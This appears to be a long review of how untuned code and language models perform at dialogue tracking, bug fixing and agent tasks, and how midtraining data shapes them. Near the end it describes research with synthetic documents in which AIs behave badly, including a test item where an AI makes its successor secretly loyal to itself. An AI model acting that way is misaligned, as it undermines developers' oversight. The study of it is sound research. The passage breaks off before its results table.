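These results show that an untuned code model can follow a dialogue rewritten as code. They don't show whether it can converse with a user, because the model never writes messages to the user. It doesn't have to choose what to ask, explain that there are no Catalan restaurants or stop at the end of its turn.

### From SQL to Python

People often refer to something they said earlier, as in "find us dinner in the same area as the hotel". An SQL query has to name the area. In *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, King and Flanigan (2023) replaced SQL with Python, where the model can set the restaurant's area to `state.hotel.area` and the program looks up the value.

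With no labelled dialogues except one example to show the format, the SQL method got 67.7% of such references right, and the Python prompt 77.1%. With 5% of the labelled data, the SQL method and the Python prompt alone did not differ significantly. The full Python system, RefPyDST, did better than both, at 81.8%.

RefPyDST also changed how the examples and answers were chosen. Its search model looked for examples that differed from one another as well as resembling the current turn. A second change corrected for answers that are common whatever the user has just said. For each candidate answer y, the system computed

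score(y) = P(y | full prompt) / P(y | examples only)^β

where β was usually between 0 and 1. An answer that was already likely from the examples alone therefore needed more support from the current turn to win.

On MultiWOZ 2.4, RefPyDST with Codex reached 55.2% with 1% of the data and 65.2% with all of it. With only the formatting example, it scored 47.9%, compared with 35.3% for the SQL method. King and Flanigan noted that methods like theirs typically need very large models.

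*Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (King and Flanigan, 2024) found that a Python prompt worked better than a SQL prompt for Codex but worse for the smaller, 15-billion-parameter StarCoder, even though StarCoder had received extra training on Python. On an earlier version of MultiWOZ, with one formatting example, Codex scored 40.9% with Python and 35.0% with SQL, while StarCoder scored 17.2% with Python and 24.6% with SQL.

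### When the model has to reply

In the 2024 study, StarCoder also had to answer the customer, which meant tracking the request, choosing what kind of reply to give and then writing it. The test was static, with the customer's lines taken from recorded dialogues.

Without labelled examples, StarCoder offered a suitable place or service in 50.0% of dialogues, but it also supplied everything the user asked for in only 19.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned chat model, scored 40.7% and 26.7% on the same measures. StarCoder therefore failed more often to complete the request after finding something suitable, but the two models had different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

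King and Flanigan then used the untuned StarCoder to train a smaller version of itself. They started with thousands of recorded conversations that had no labels for the customer's requests or the agent's actions. For each turn, StarCoder generated several possible labels. For requests, the system chose the label with the highest P(label) × P(user's words | label), which favors a label that would explain what the user said.

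A 3-billion-parameter StarCoder trained on these labels then relabelled the conversations, and the new labels served as training data for the final model, which also had 3 billion parameters. The final model completed 68.3% of dialogues, compared with 61.7% for a version trained on human labels. It tracked the dialogue state correctly at 39.7% of turns, close to Codex's best score in the same study, although it is less than a tenth of the size usually given for Codex.

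Small size alone doesn't explain the untuned model's failures. The larger StarCoder could produce useful labels, and training made it do so far more reliably. But the training data included thousands of conversations about the same kinds of booking, so the trained model's success is only weak evidence of how it would handle open conversation.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result either. A search of StarCoder's public training data found 42 turns labelled with the dialogue state and 42 labelled with the agent's actions, but no complete labelled dialogue. Half of the action labels were wrong. In a separate test, adding these turns to the prompt lowered the completion rate from 15% to 14%. Outsiders could not run the same search for Codex because its training data isn't public.

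### Copying mistakes

A model trained to continue text may reproduce the faults in it. Codex's developers tested this in a 2021 study by putting example functions in the prompt before the task. Some examples were correct, and others had subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a wrong character. The buggy code often still ran but gave wrong answers.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. This behavior makes sense for a model trained to predict text, since a file with several bugs probably contains more, but it doesn't help a programmer who wants working code.

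The developers called this misalignment, as distinct from incompetence. Their use of the term requires that the model can produce the output the user wants and can tell when the user wants it. Codex met the first condition, because it wrote better code when shown good examples. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning could teach it to recognise a request for correct code.

One objection is that the buggy prompts affected the model only because they were unfamiliar. The developers thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub has plenty of code with the same kinds of bugs. Their case still rests partly on that untested assumption about fine-tuning. Whatever the behavior is called, it is a serious practical problem in a conversation, where the model's own earlier mistakes become part of the next prompt.

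One sample answer in StarCoder's assistant prompt, meant to find the best-paid person in a salary file, would crash because it tries to select rows by number from an object that Python can only read in order. Prompts can also improve a model's code. Presenting the code as a solution file and adding the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise" raised StarCoder's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 33.6% to 40.8%. The same approach barely changed StarCoderBase's score, and a version without the file name lowered the score of a 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model.

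*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found a related problem with bugs that programmers had made. It had seven models complete code at places where a bug had once appeared. Across the models, 44.44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the original ones. Tuning evidently doesn't remove the tendency, since GPT-4, a tuned model, got 12.27% of these completions right, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code.

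Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested small open models, including StarCoder2 and the base version of SmolLM3, on 16,899 pairs of Java bugs and fixes. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. They repeated the bug more often when it was in their training data, but having seen the fix helped only marginally. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found neither version in the training data for about 67% of the pairs.

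The models' probabilities were less consistent than their output. The lowest and highest token probabilities in each line both favored the fix in every group, whether or not the training data contained the bug. Another measure switched to favoring the bug when the training data contained only the bug. A model's probabilities can therefore favor the correct code by some measures even when it writes the bug.

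### Small code models since 2025

Developers now often release a small code model in both a base version and an instruction-tuned "instruct" version. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder at several sizes. The instruct models were generally better when a task included structured guidance in words, but the base models were still better at infilling, which means writing the missing code between two existing pieces.

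The base and instruct models both did infilling in the format they had learned in pretraining. Only the instruct models received instructions in a chat template, so that part of the study varied the prompt as well as the training. Some of the instruct models' errors came from doing too much, such as adding an unnecessary branch that broke the code.

Chang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base themselves and tested it along the way to see when the change happens. The model got better at following instructions and generally worse at infilling, though neither trend was steady. Its left-to-right code completion improved overall, but less so in the later stages. These tasks are all single-turn, whereas researchers have run some multi-turn tests on Code Llama, Meta's 2023 code model, before and after tuning.

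Work on dialogue as code has moved towards fine-tuned models and programs that check their output. In *PyTOD*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one or more lines of Python for each user turn, then ran the code in a simulated booking system. If the model writes `to_city` where the system expects `destination_city`, a language model picks the right name from a list. If the user gives a departure date when asked but the code omits it, another prompt asks for the missing value. This addresses the kind of omission that Codex made with the hotel.

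PyTOD set a new best result for state tracking on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, where 77% of test dialogues involve a service not seen in training. Its reliability comes from the whole system, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do on its own.

General instruction-tuned models still handle changes of mind like the diner's poorly. Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight such models, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, in *Lost with a Map*. They call an unmodified model the "Base LM", but all eight were already instruction-tuned.

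After the user switched from one value to another, the researchers could still read both from the models' internal states. To measure how much the old value still mattered, they blocked the model's access to the user's first mention of it. On average, this had a little under half the effect it had when the value was still current. A diner's earlier request for Catalan food, for example, could still influence the model's choice after the diner had asked for French. Four turns after a change, half of the models depended more on the first mention of the old value than on that of the new one, and the other half showed no clear difference.

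A stricter test used pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which of two values was current. A model scored only when it got both dialogues in a pair right, so one that ignored the cue would score zero. Qwen-7B scored 2.7% and Llama-70B 72.1%, which suggests that size still matters for this skill after tuning.

Dokme and Heck also let five models issue database queries in live interactions. Only 31.8% of the models' queries were exactly right, and the models completed 27.2% of tasks. Qwen-7B left 687 conditions out of its queries. For 230 of these, it showed little internal sign of tracking the condition. For another 197, it seemed to have the right information but didn't put it in the query.

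A separate controller read the models' internal states and edited their queries. This nearly doubled the share of queries that were exactly right, to 62.1%, but raised task completion much less, to 37.1%.

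## Running an untuned model as an agent

A program can log an agent's work just as it keeps a transcript of a conversation. The log alternates between the agent's commands and their results, and a base model can extend it one command at a time. *ReAct* (2022) popularised a version in which the agent also writes short thoughts between actions. One of its tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating food. Google's base model PaLM-540B, prompted with logs of completed chores, succeeded on 71% of tasks in the best trial.

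Small models did much worse with this kind of prompt. In *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), the best of eight small models, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, scored 40%. The untuned Gemma 2 sometimes picked up a hand towel when the task called for a cloth.

Chores in a game need only a handful of simple actions, but an agent fixing a bug in real software has to find the faulty code, change it, check the change and decide when to stop.

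### Questions cut from successful runs

In October 2025, Qin and colleagues wrote in *APTBench* that testing base models on whole agent tasks was "not feasible" because the models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn work. They still wanted an early measure of a model's promise as an agent, since its core abilities are expensive to change after pretraining. General benchmarks gave little guidance. Six models had base versions that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their tuned versions differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

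Their substitute was a set of 5,982 questions about software and web research, many taken from records of successful work. A typical question gives the task and the steps so far, and the model has to supply the next one. If that step is a plan, the model chooses from a list. In one software example, the right choice is to rerun a script to check whether the bug is gone, and the wrong choices are steps the agent took later. If the step is a command, the model has to write it out exactly. In other questions, the model has to identify the faulty lines in a file, the patch that works or the claims a web page supports.

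This suits a base model because every question is a text to complete. Most prompts contain three solved examples, and multiple-choice prompts end with an opening bracket, so the next token should be an answer letter.

On APTBench's software questions, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 24.27, 38.75 and 41.62. Qin and colleagues took the jump between the two smallest as a sign that a model must reach a minimum size to work as an agent. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored highest, at 52.56. Base models' APTBench scores tracked their tuned versions' results on SWE-bench Verified much better than their scores on general benchmarks did.

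The questions have two weaknesses as a test of agents. Like other static tests, they never make the model continue from its own mistakes. Exact matching also penalises sensible alternatives. In one example, a user setting up a project has just installed two Python packages, and the only answer marked correct is the command to install a third, `requests`, although nothing in the prompt indicates which package comes next.

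A single type of question could also change the ranking. GLM-4.5, a base model with 355 billion parameters, scored zero on writing the next command in a bug fix, although it did well at writing setup commands. The zero pulled its software average down to 40.27, just below the 41.60 of the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Without that type of question, GLM-4.5 would have led 46.0 to 43.3. It later fixed about twice as many real bugs per run as Qwen3-30B.

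*PACE* (2026) takes the static approach further by predicting scores on agent benchmarks from 100 ordinary questions. Its predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. For SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were right about which of two models was better 78.54% of the time. A developer can use these predictions to choose between models, but they don't show whether a model gets stuck, tests its changes or gives up early.

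### ASAP: a log for the model to continue

Eight of the nine APTBench researchers later tested base models on whole tasks, using a method called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), published in October 2026. Ordinary scaffolds rely on a system prompt, a chat template and a fixed format for calling tools. According to Qin and colleagues, a base model placed in an unmodified scaffold often produces malformed or unstable logs. ASAP changes how the scaffold communicates with the model and leaves the model's weights alone.

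The first change is the format. Each step has a "Thinking" heading in Markdown, followed by ordinary prose. The command comes next, between XML tags, and the computer's output goes between another pair of tags. This looks like the technical notes and command-line logs in pretraining data.

ASAP also starts each task for the base model by putting the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's attempt in the prompt. Every base model gets the same three steps for a given task.

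The last change deals with two common ways the model gets stuck. If the model submits without having edited any source file, the program rejects the submission and adds a hint to make an edit first. If the model does this again, the program accepts the submission as a failure. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the program blocks the repeat and suggests a different approach. After a second bout of repetition, the program ends the run.

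### One bug from start to finish

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a small task involving Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break because its pattern for a valid username finished with a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The original programmers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. They had to do this twice, once for ASCII names and once for names in Unicode, which covers other alphabets.

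An agent working on this task gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests used to judge its fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

In a hypothetical ASAP run, the prompt contains the bug report and three steps borrowed from a tuned model, which searches for the username rules, prints the file that contains them and looks at the existing tests. The prompt ends with a new "Thinking" heading. The base model writes that the dollar sign allows a line break, then writes a command to replace the dollar sign. The program stops the model as soon as it closes the command's tag, because the model could otherwise invent the computer's reply. The program then runs the command on a real copy of Django and adds the actual output and another heading to the log.

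The model might next write a short script to test a name with a line break, then run the existing tests and submit. If it changed only the ASCII pattern and tested only an ASCII name, its own check would pass, but the hidden test of the Unicode pattern would fail. The model has at most 30 steps, with up to 2,048 tokens for the thought and command in each.

### Results on three benchmarks

Qin and colleagues ran each of six base models eight times on every task. For SWE-bench Verified, they used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, to see how much the surrounding program mattered.

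Of the other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks carried out at a command line. Its developers repaired 28 of them that May, including one whose instructions called for one database language while its tests expected another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The second, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), has research questions that an agent must answer from a fixed collection of web documents, which makes results easier to reproduce than those from searching the live web. According to *CORE* (2026), it contains 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including irrelevant ones chosen because they look relevant.

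The table gives Pass@1 as a percentage, followed in brackets by the number of tasks solved in all eight runs. "A3B" in a model's name means the model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 (0) | 4.67 (0) | 12.50 (4) | 14.64 (20) |
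| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 (0) | 4.00 (0) | 13.76 (5) | 17.36 (29) |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 (4) | 19.73 (11) | 16.01 (6) | 23.34 (80) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 (16) | 32.95 (51) | 19.80 (10) | 20.53 (54) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 (67) | 39.23 (69) | 26.69 (11) | 26.31 (97) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 (82) | 37.52 (70) | 25.84 (10) | 29.44 (125) |

Every base model completed some whole tasks of every kind, so APTBench's premise was too strong. The best of them still score far below the best tuned agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* in September 2026, compared with 26.69% for the strongest base model here.

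The ranking depends little on model size. Qwen3.5-9B, the only small model in the group, fixed more bugs than GLM-4.5, which is almost 40 times larger, though the smaller model did slightly worse at research. The newer Qwen3.5-35B fixed more than four times as many bugs per run as Qwen3-30B, which is about the same size. Differences in pretraining data are a likely reason, since Qin and colleagues saw one model improve greatly after its developers added agent trajectories to that data.

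The scaffold made a big difference to some models. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points from the move to OpenHands, and the number of bugs it fixed every time rose from 16 to 51. Qwen3-30B lost almost half its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order, but any single score for a base model's reliability as an agent also reflects the scaffold.

### Reliability concentrated in particular tasks

Chance alone can't explain the 82 bugs that MiMo fixed every time with SWE-agent. Suppose that every bug had been equally hard, so that the model had a 37.7% chance of fixing any of them on each attempt. The chance of eight successes in a row would then be

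0.377⁸ ≈ 0.0004

which across 500 tasks comes to about 0.2 of a task. The same assumption predicts that MiMo would fix nearly 98% of the bugs at least once. It actually fixed 59.4%.

MiMo always fixed 82 of the bugs, never fixed 203, and fixed the other 215 about half the time. Its average of 37.70% roughly describes its performance only on those 215.

Some of the unevenness comes from differences in how hard the tasks are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the benchmark's annotators thought an experienced engineer could fix 39% of the bugs in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They expected only three to take more than four hours.

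Some tasks are almost impossible to pass because their tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

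Memorisation could have the opposite effect and make a task easy every time. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the Django username task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI found similar signs of memorisation in every leading model it tested. The repositories are public, so the base models may have memorised fixes too. Qin and colleagues found that the models rarely tried to look up answers online, but didn't check whether the models had memorised them.

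The borrowed openings may also contribute, because an opening that happens to show the faulty line would help every run that started from it.

Qwen3-30B did not fix any bug in all eight runs. On the 24.20% of bugs it fixed at least once, it succeeded in an average of 2.4 runs, compared with 5.1 for MiMo. On Terminal-Bench it solved only 18 tasks at least once, but it solved those in an average of 5.4 of eight runs. How consistently a base model repeats its successes evidently depends on the task.

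Tuned agents are inconsistent on hard coding tasks too. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep building on their own code, Gemini 4 Argon solved 10.1% of tasks in a single attempt and 27.5% at least once in four attempts.

### The effect of the log's format

Qin and colleagues tested a combination of Markdown and XML against three other formats, including JSON, a data format that requires correctly placed quotation marks and brackets. They ran two models three times on each of 100 SWE-bench tasks.

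| Format | Qwen3.5-35B, Pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B, Pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 13.00 | 14.67 | 30.00 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 35.00 | 30.67 | 47.00 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 52.00 |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

Qwen3.5-35B fixed between seven and eight times as many bugs with thoughts in Markdown and commands in XML as it did with JSON, using the same weights. A researcher who had tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could hardly work as an agent. Untuned code models tracked restaurant bookings much better in SQL than in a plain list, probably also because they had seen far more text in that form.

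XML's advantage over plain Markdown suggests that clear boundaries help too. A base model has to close a command before the program can run it, and a closing tag gives it an obvious way to do that. XML alone and the combined format differ by only four to six points on 100 tasks, so that gap is less certain than the failure of JSON.

### Wrong edits and missing edits

The two models also failed differently on the same 100 tasks. Qwen3.5-35B more often produced a set of code changes (a patch) that didn't fix the bug, while MiMo more often produced nothing.

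| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 99 | 126 |
| Wrong patch | 128 | 73 |
| No patch | 73 | 101 |

When Qwen3.5-35B changed the code, its patch was correct 43.6% of the time. Its failed patches had a median of 16 changed lines, against 11 for MiMo's. Nineteen of Qwen's failed patches left the product's own code unchanged, and 44 broke something that had worked before. Qin and colleagues read its failures and found that it often edited the wrong layer of the program, implemented only part of what the report described, or changed more than it needed to.

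When MiMo changed the code, it was right 63.3% of the time, but in a third of its runs it made no change. Instead, it often kept exploring the repository, sometimes repeating the same search. The program ended 8% of its runs for repetition, compared with 3% of Qwen3.5-35B's.

Qwen3.5-35B would benefit from examples of small, exact repairs, and MiMo from examples in which an agent stops investigating, commits to a theory and tests it. Even if MiMo tried to fix every bug, its success rate might not reach 63.3%, because the bugs it never tried to fix may well have been the harder ones.

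Both models usually failed to submit their work. Across all 500 tasks, only 20.57% of Qwen3.5-35B's runs and 26.81% of MiMo's ended with a submission. When a run reached the step limit, the program graded whatever changes the model had made. Both success rates are higher than the submission rates, so in more than one run in ten the model fixed the bug without submitting. Base models have the same trouble ending a good answer in conversation.

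### How much the borrowed opening helps

The opening is the part of ASAP most open to criticism, because a tuned model wrote it for the same task that the base model has to solve. Qin and colleagues checked that the openings didn't contain the fix, but they acknowledge that an opening can reveal how the repository is organised or show files that turn out to matter. In the Django example, the opening prints the right file, which puts the faulty pattern in the base model's context before it has done anything.

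They tested shorter openings on the 100-task sample:

| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B, Pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B, Pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 41.00 | 28.00 | 46.00 |
| 1 | 27.67 | 43.00 | 32.00 | 53.00 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

The top row is the best evidence that base models can do this work. With no borrowed steps, the two models kept about 73% and 67% of their success rates. They still had the log format and could still receive a hint, and Qin and colleagues didn't report results without hints. If the same proportions held for the whole benchmark, the scores of 34.23% and 37.70% would both drop to about 25%.

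The opening also affects comparisons between models. MiMo led at every opening length, by four points with no opening and by nine with a three-step opening. Its lead may have been larger with three steps because the opening replaces some of the exploration in which MiMo tends to get lost.

The borrowed steps help in two ways that these figures don't separate. They show the format of a thought, a command and a result, and they do some of the investigation the task requires. Qin and colleagues emphasise the demonstration of the format. To check that their results didn't depend on particular openings, they had another tuned model, GLM-5.3-Flash, write a second set. No score changed by more than three points, but the second set came from attempts at the same tasks, so it could have pointed to the same files. They didn't test openings from a different task, which would have separated the two effects.

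In experiments with openings longer than three steps, some openings included parts of the correct patch. A tuned agent can evidently be close to the answer by its fourth or fifth step, which suggests that its first three steps sometimes cover much of the search.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), more than half of Nemotron-3 30B's failures happened because it didn't find the right file. When the 550-billion-parameter version failed, it usually found the right lines but wrote a bad patch, so an opening that finds the file would probably help the smaller model more.

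Other work with tuned models suggests that both kinds of help are real. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) varied the example logs for the household game. Success fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of chore from the model's own, even though the actions were nearly the same. The content of the thoughts often mattered less. GPT-4 did better when a stock phrase with no useful information replaced the thoughts, although Claude Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%. If base models respond in the same way, an opening from an unrelated task would help them less than one from the task they have to do.

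Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had weaker models take over from stronger ones partway through SWE-bench tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 54.6% of tasks alone and 65.6% when it continued Opus 4.7's work. When the researchers kept Opus's edits but removed its log, Haiku solved 60.9%, so the log was useful. These handoffs provided far more than ASAP does. Even at the earliest handoff point, the fastest 5% of the stronger model's runs had already finished, and the weaker model inherited any edits made so far.

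Starting from another agent's work can also hurt performance. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), leading agents did 20.6 to 53.5 points worse this way than from a clean start. ASAP avoids most of this risk by stopping after three steps, when the tuned model usually hasn't changed much yet.

ASAP tested the opening only on software bugs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a tuned model's first few searches could find a document that contains half the answer, or find nothing useful. Nobody has measured how much of MiMo's 29.44% score there came from the opening.

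## How pretraining data brings a base model closer to an assistant

Some of the base models that did well as agents may have been trained on examples of agents at work during pretraining. Developers now often end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. The mix often includes questions with answers, instructions with responses, and logs of agents using tools. After this stage, a model can still be labeled "base" even though it has been trained on many examples of an assistant's work.

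### Instructions in the pretraining mix

The Allen Institute for AI published the full midtraining mix for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Of 100 billion tokens, about 6% were instruction data, 14% were synthetic question-and-answer pairs, and 8% were reasoning traces, mostly written by other models. Some of the instruction data came from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning set. The developers included it to prepare the model for post-training.

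Olmo 3's developers removed the chat markers from the Tülu data and joined the messages with blank lines. The model therefore saw many requests followed by suitable answers, but didn't learn a chat template from them.

The mix also contained 10.7 billion tokens of math text that the developers of an earlier Olmo model had made to raise scores on GSM8K, a test of school math. In a trial, training on about half of this text, mixed with web pages, raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. The Olmo3-32B base model had therefore already trained extensively on this kind of problem, which helps explain how Vergara-Browne and colleagues could raise its school-math score so much with a very short program.

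Even a little instruction data seems to help. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that including about 1% instruction data significantly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later and makes reinforcement learning more effective. *OctoThinker* (2025) tested a mix with 1% instruction data and found that the mix's advantage appeared after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

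Another reason to move this material earlier in training is that very long instruction tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, according to Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Their midtraining recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models is 10% agent logs, written in the Nemotron chat template. They trained the model to predict only the agent's turns, as in instruction tuning. When they also trained it to predict the computer's output, its later success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 27.5% instead of 37.8%.

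Olmo 3 Base has already been through midtraining, whereas Singhal and colleagues use "base" for the checkpoint before it.

### Nine checkpoints of one model

Qin and colleagues tracked the effect of such data in a 30-billion-parameter base model they had trained themselves. They tested nine of its checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified using ASAP, their scaffold for untuned models, with eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks.

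After Stage 1, which was general pretraining, the program could already parse 88.81% of the model's turns, and 79.78% of the model's tool calls were valid. The borrowed opening steps presumably helped.

Stage 2 added question-and-answer and instruction data, but no agent logs. Parsable turns rose to 99.41% and valid tool calls to 97.06%, so the model made few formatting errors. But it produced a usable patch in only 36.33% of runs and fixed the bug in 10.15%.

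In stage 3, the developers added agent logs and extended the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The success rate rose to 27.30%. The model edited source files more often and got stuck in repetitive loops much less often. It tested its work in 65.64% of runs and produced a usable patch in 63.88%.

The share of the model's usable patches that were correct also rose, from about 28% at the end of stage 2 to about 43% at the end of stage 3. If the model had written more patches but the share had stayed the same, its success rate would have reached about 18%. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from attempting more fixes, and the rest from getting a larger share of them right.

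This barely showed up on ordinary benchmarks. Over the last third of stage 3, the model's average score on tests of knowledge, math, reasoning and code rose by 0.09 points, while its success rate on real bugs rose by 4.35 points. The pattern was reversed over the last third of stage 2, when the average test score rose by 2.31 points and the success rate on bugs rose by 0.73.

### Agent data or longer context?

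The jump in stage 3 has two possible causes, because the agent logs and the longer context were introduced together. At ASAP's limit of 2,048 tokens per step, four full steps could fill an 8,000-token window before counting the computer's output. Qin and colleagues ran the stage 2 model beyond its trained length with YaRN, a method for stretching the context window. The model may have failed because its training data had no examples of an agent fixing a bug, or because it couldn't keep using earlier parts of a log longer than any text it had trained on. Testing each cause separately would take two more versions of stage 3, one with the logs at the old context length and one with longer text but no logs.

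Later stages extended the context to 256,000 tokens and kept the agent logs, but the success rate rose only to 30.65%, so very long context evidently added little. The step from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens could still have mattered a great deal, since many bug-fixing runs may fit only in the larger window.

The effect of the instruction data in stage 2 is also hard to isolate, because that stage introduced higher-quality text and a falling learning rate at the same time. A falling learning rate makes each training update smaller and often improves a model by itself. The cleaner formatting at the end of stage 2 is consistent with what instruction data should teach, but the other changes may have contributed to it.

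Singhal and colleagues came closer to running the missing experiment. They midtrained a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 256,000, once with agent logs and once without. They then gave both versions and the original checkpoint the same instruction tuning, which focused on agent tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column averages SWE-bench Verified over six scaffolds.

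| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Six-scaffold average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Long context, no agent logs | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 | 49.9 |
| Long context with agent logs | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 | 59.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the logs. It was largest in unfamiliar scaffolds, probably because the logs came from more than ten scaffolds, though the study didn't test logs from just one. Another Nemotron checkpoint, with its context extended to a million tokens but no midtraining, scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified after the same tuning. Singhal and colleagues attributed its small differences from the original checkpoint to chance.

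This makes agent data the more likely cause of the jump in Qin and colleagues' study, but it isn't conclusive. The Nemotron scores come from tuned models, and the tuning could have taught the short-context checkpoint to handle long logs, whereas an untuned model would not have had that training. Each comparison is also a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a gain of similar size, from 12.4% to 17.7% on SWE-bench Verified, after agentic midtraining was added to a lightweight model and post-training was kept comparable.

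### Answering without a chat template

Question-and-answer data can also change how a base model responds to a bare question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition math questions in three formats. One was the question alone. The "R1 template" introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, with tags around the thoughts and the answer. The "Qwen-Math template" used chat markers and included an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o-mini classified each response by whether it tried to answer the question, even incorrectly, or only continued the text.

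Without a template, the three Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often, which led Liu and colleagues to call it "a nearly pure base model".

Templates could also ruin the Qwen models' answers. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five math benchmarks.

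| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Qwen base models did much worse when prompted with solved examples, the usual method for base models, than when given only the question. Qwen's developers had disclosed that they used question-and-answer data from chat models in pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would make an answer the natural continuation of a question, but couldn't confirm this without the training data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes Qwen2.5's ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data, and cautions that these models may not represent base models in general.

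The choice of template can make later training look much more beneficial than it is. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each format, and given suitable questions, all three versions reached about 40%. That is a gain of about 32 points over the untrained model's score with the R1 template, but only about 7 over its score with the bare question. Much of the larger gain is just recovery of performance lost to the template.

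A base model pretrained on many answers may still be unable to process chat markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base with chat-formatted prompts, but the model produced gibberish, so the study had to use plain text.

### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data can also influence which choices a model predicts an AI assistant will make. One explanation is the persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. On this view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. Stories and articles about AI would then affect what that character is like.

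*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline used ordinary web text. Another model used that text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two used the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots. In one model's documents, AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

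The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

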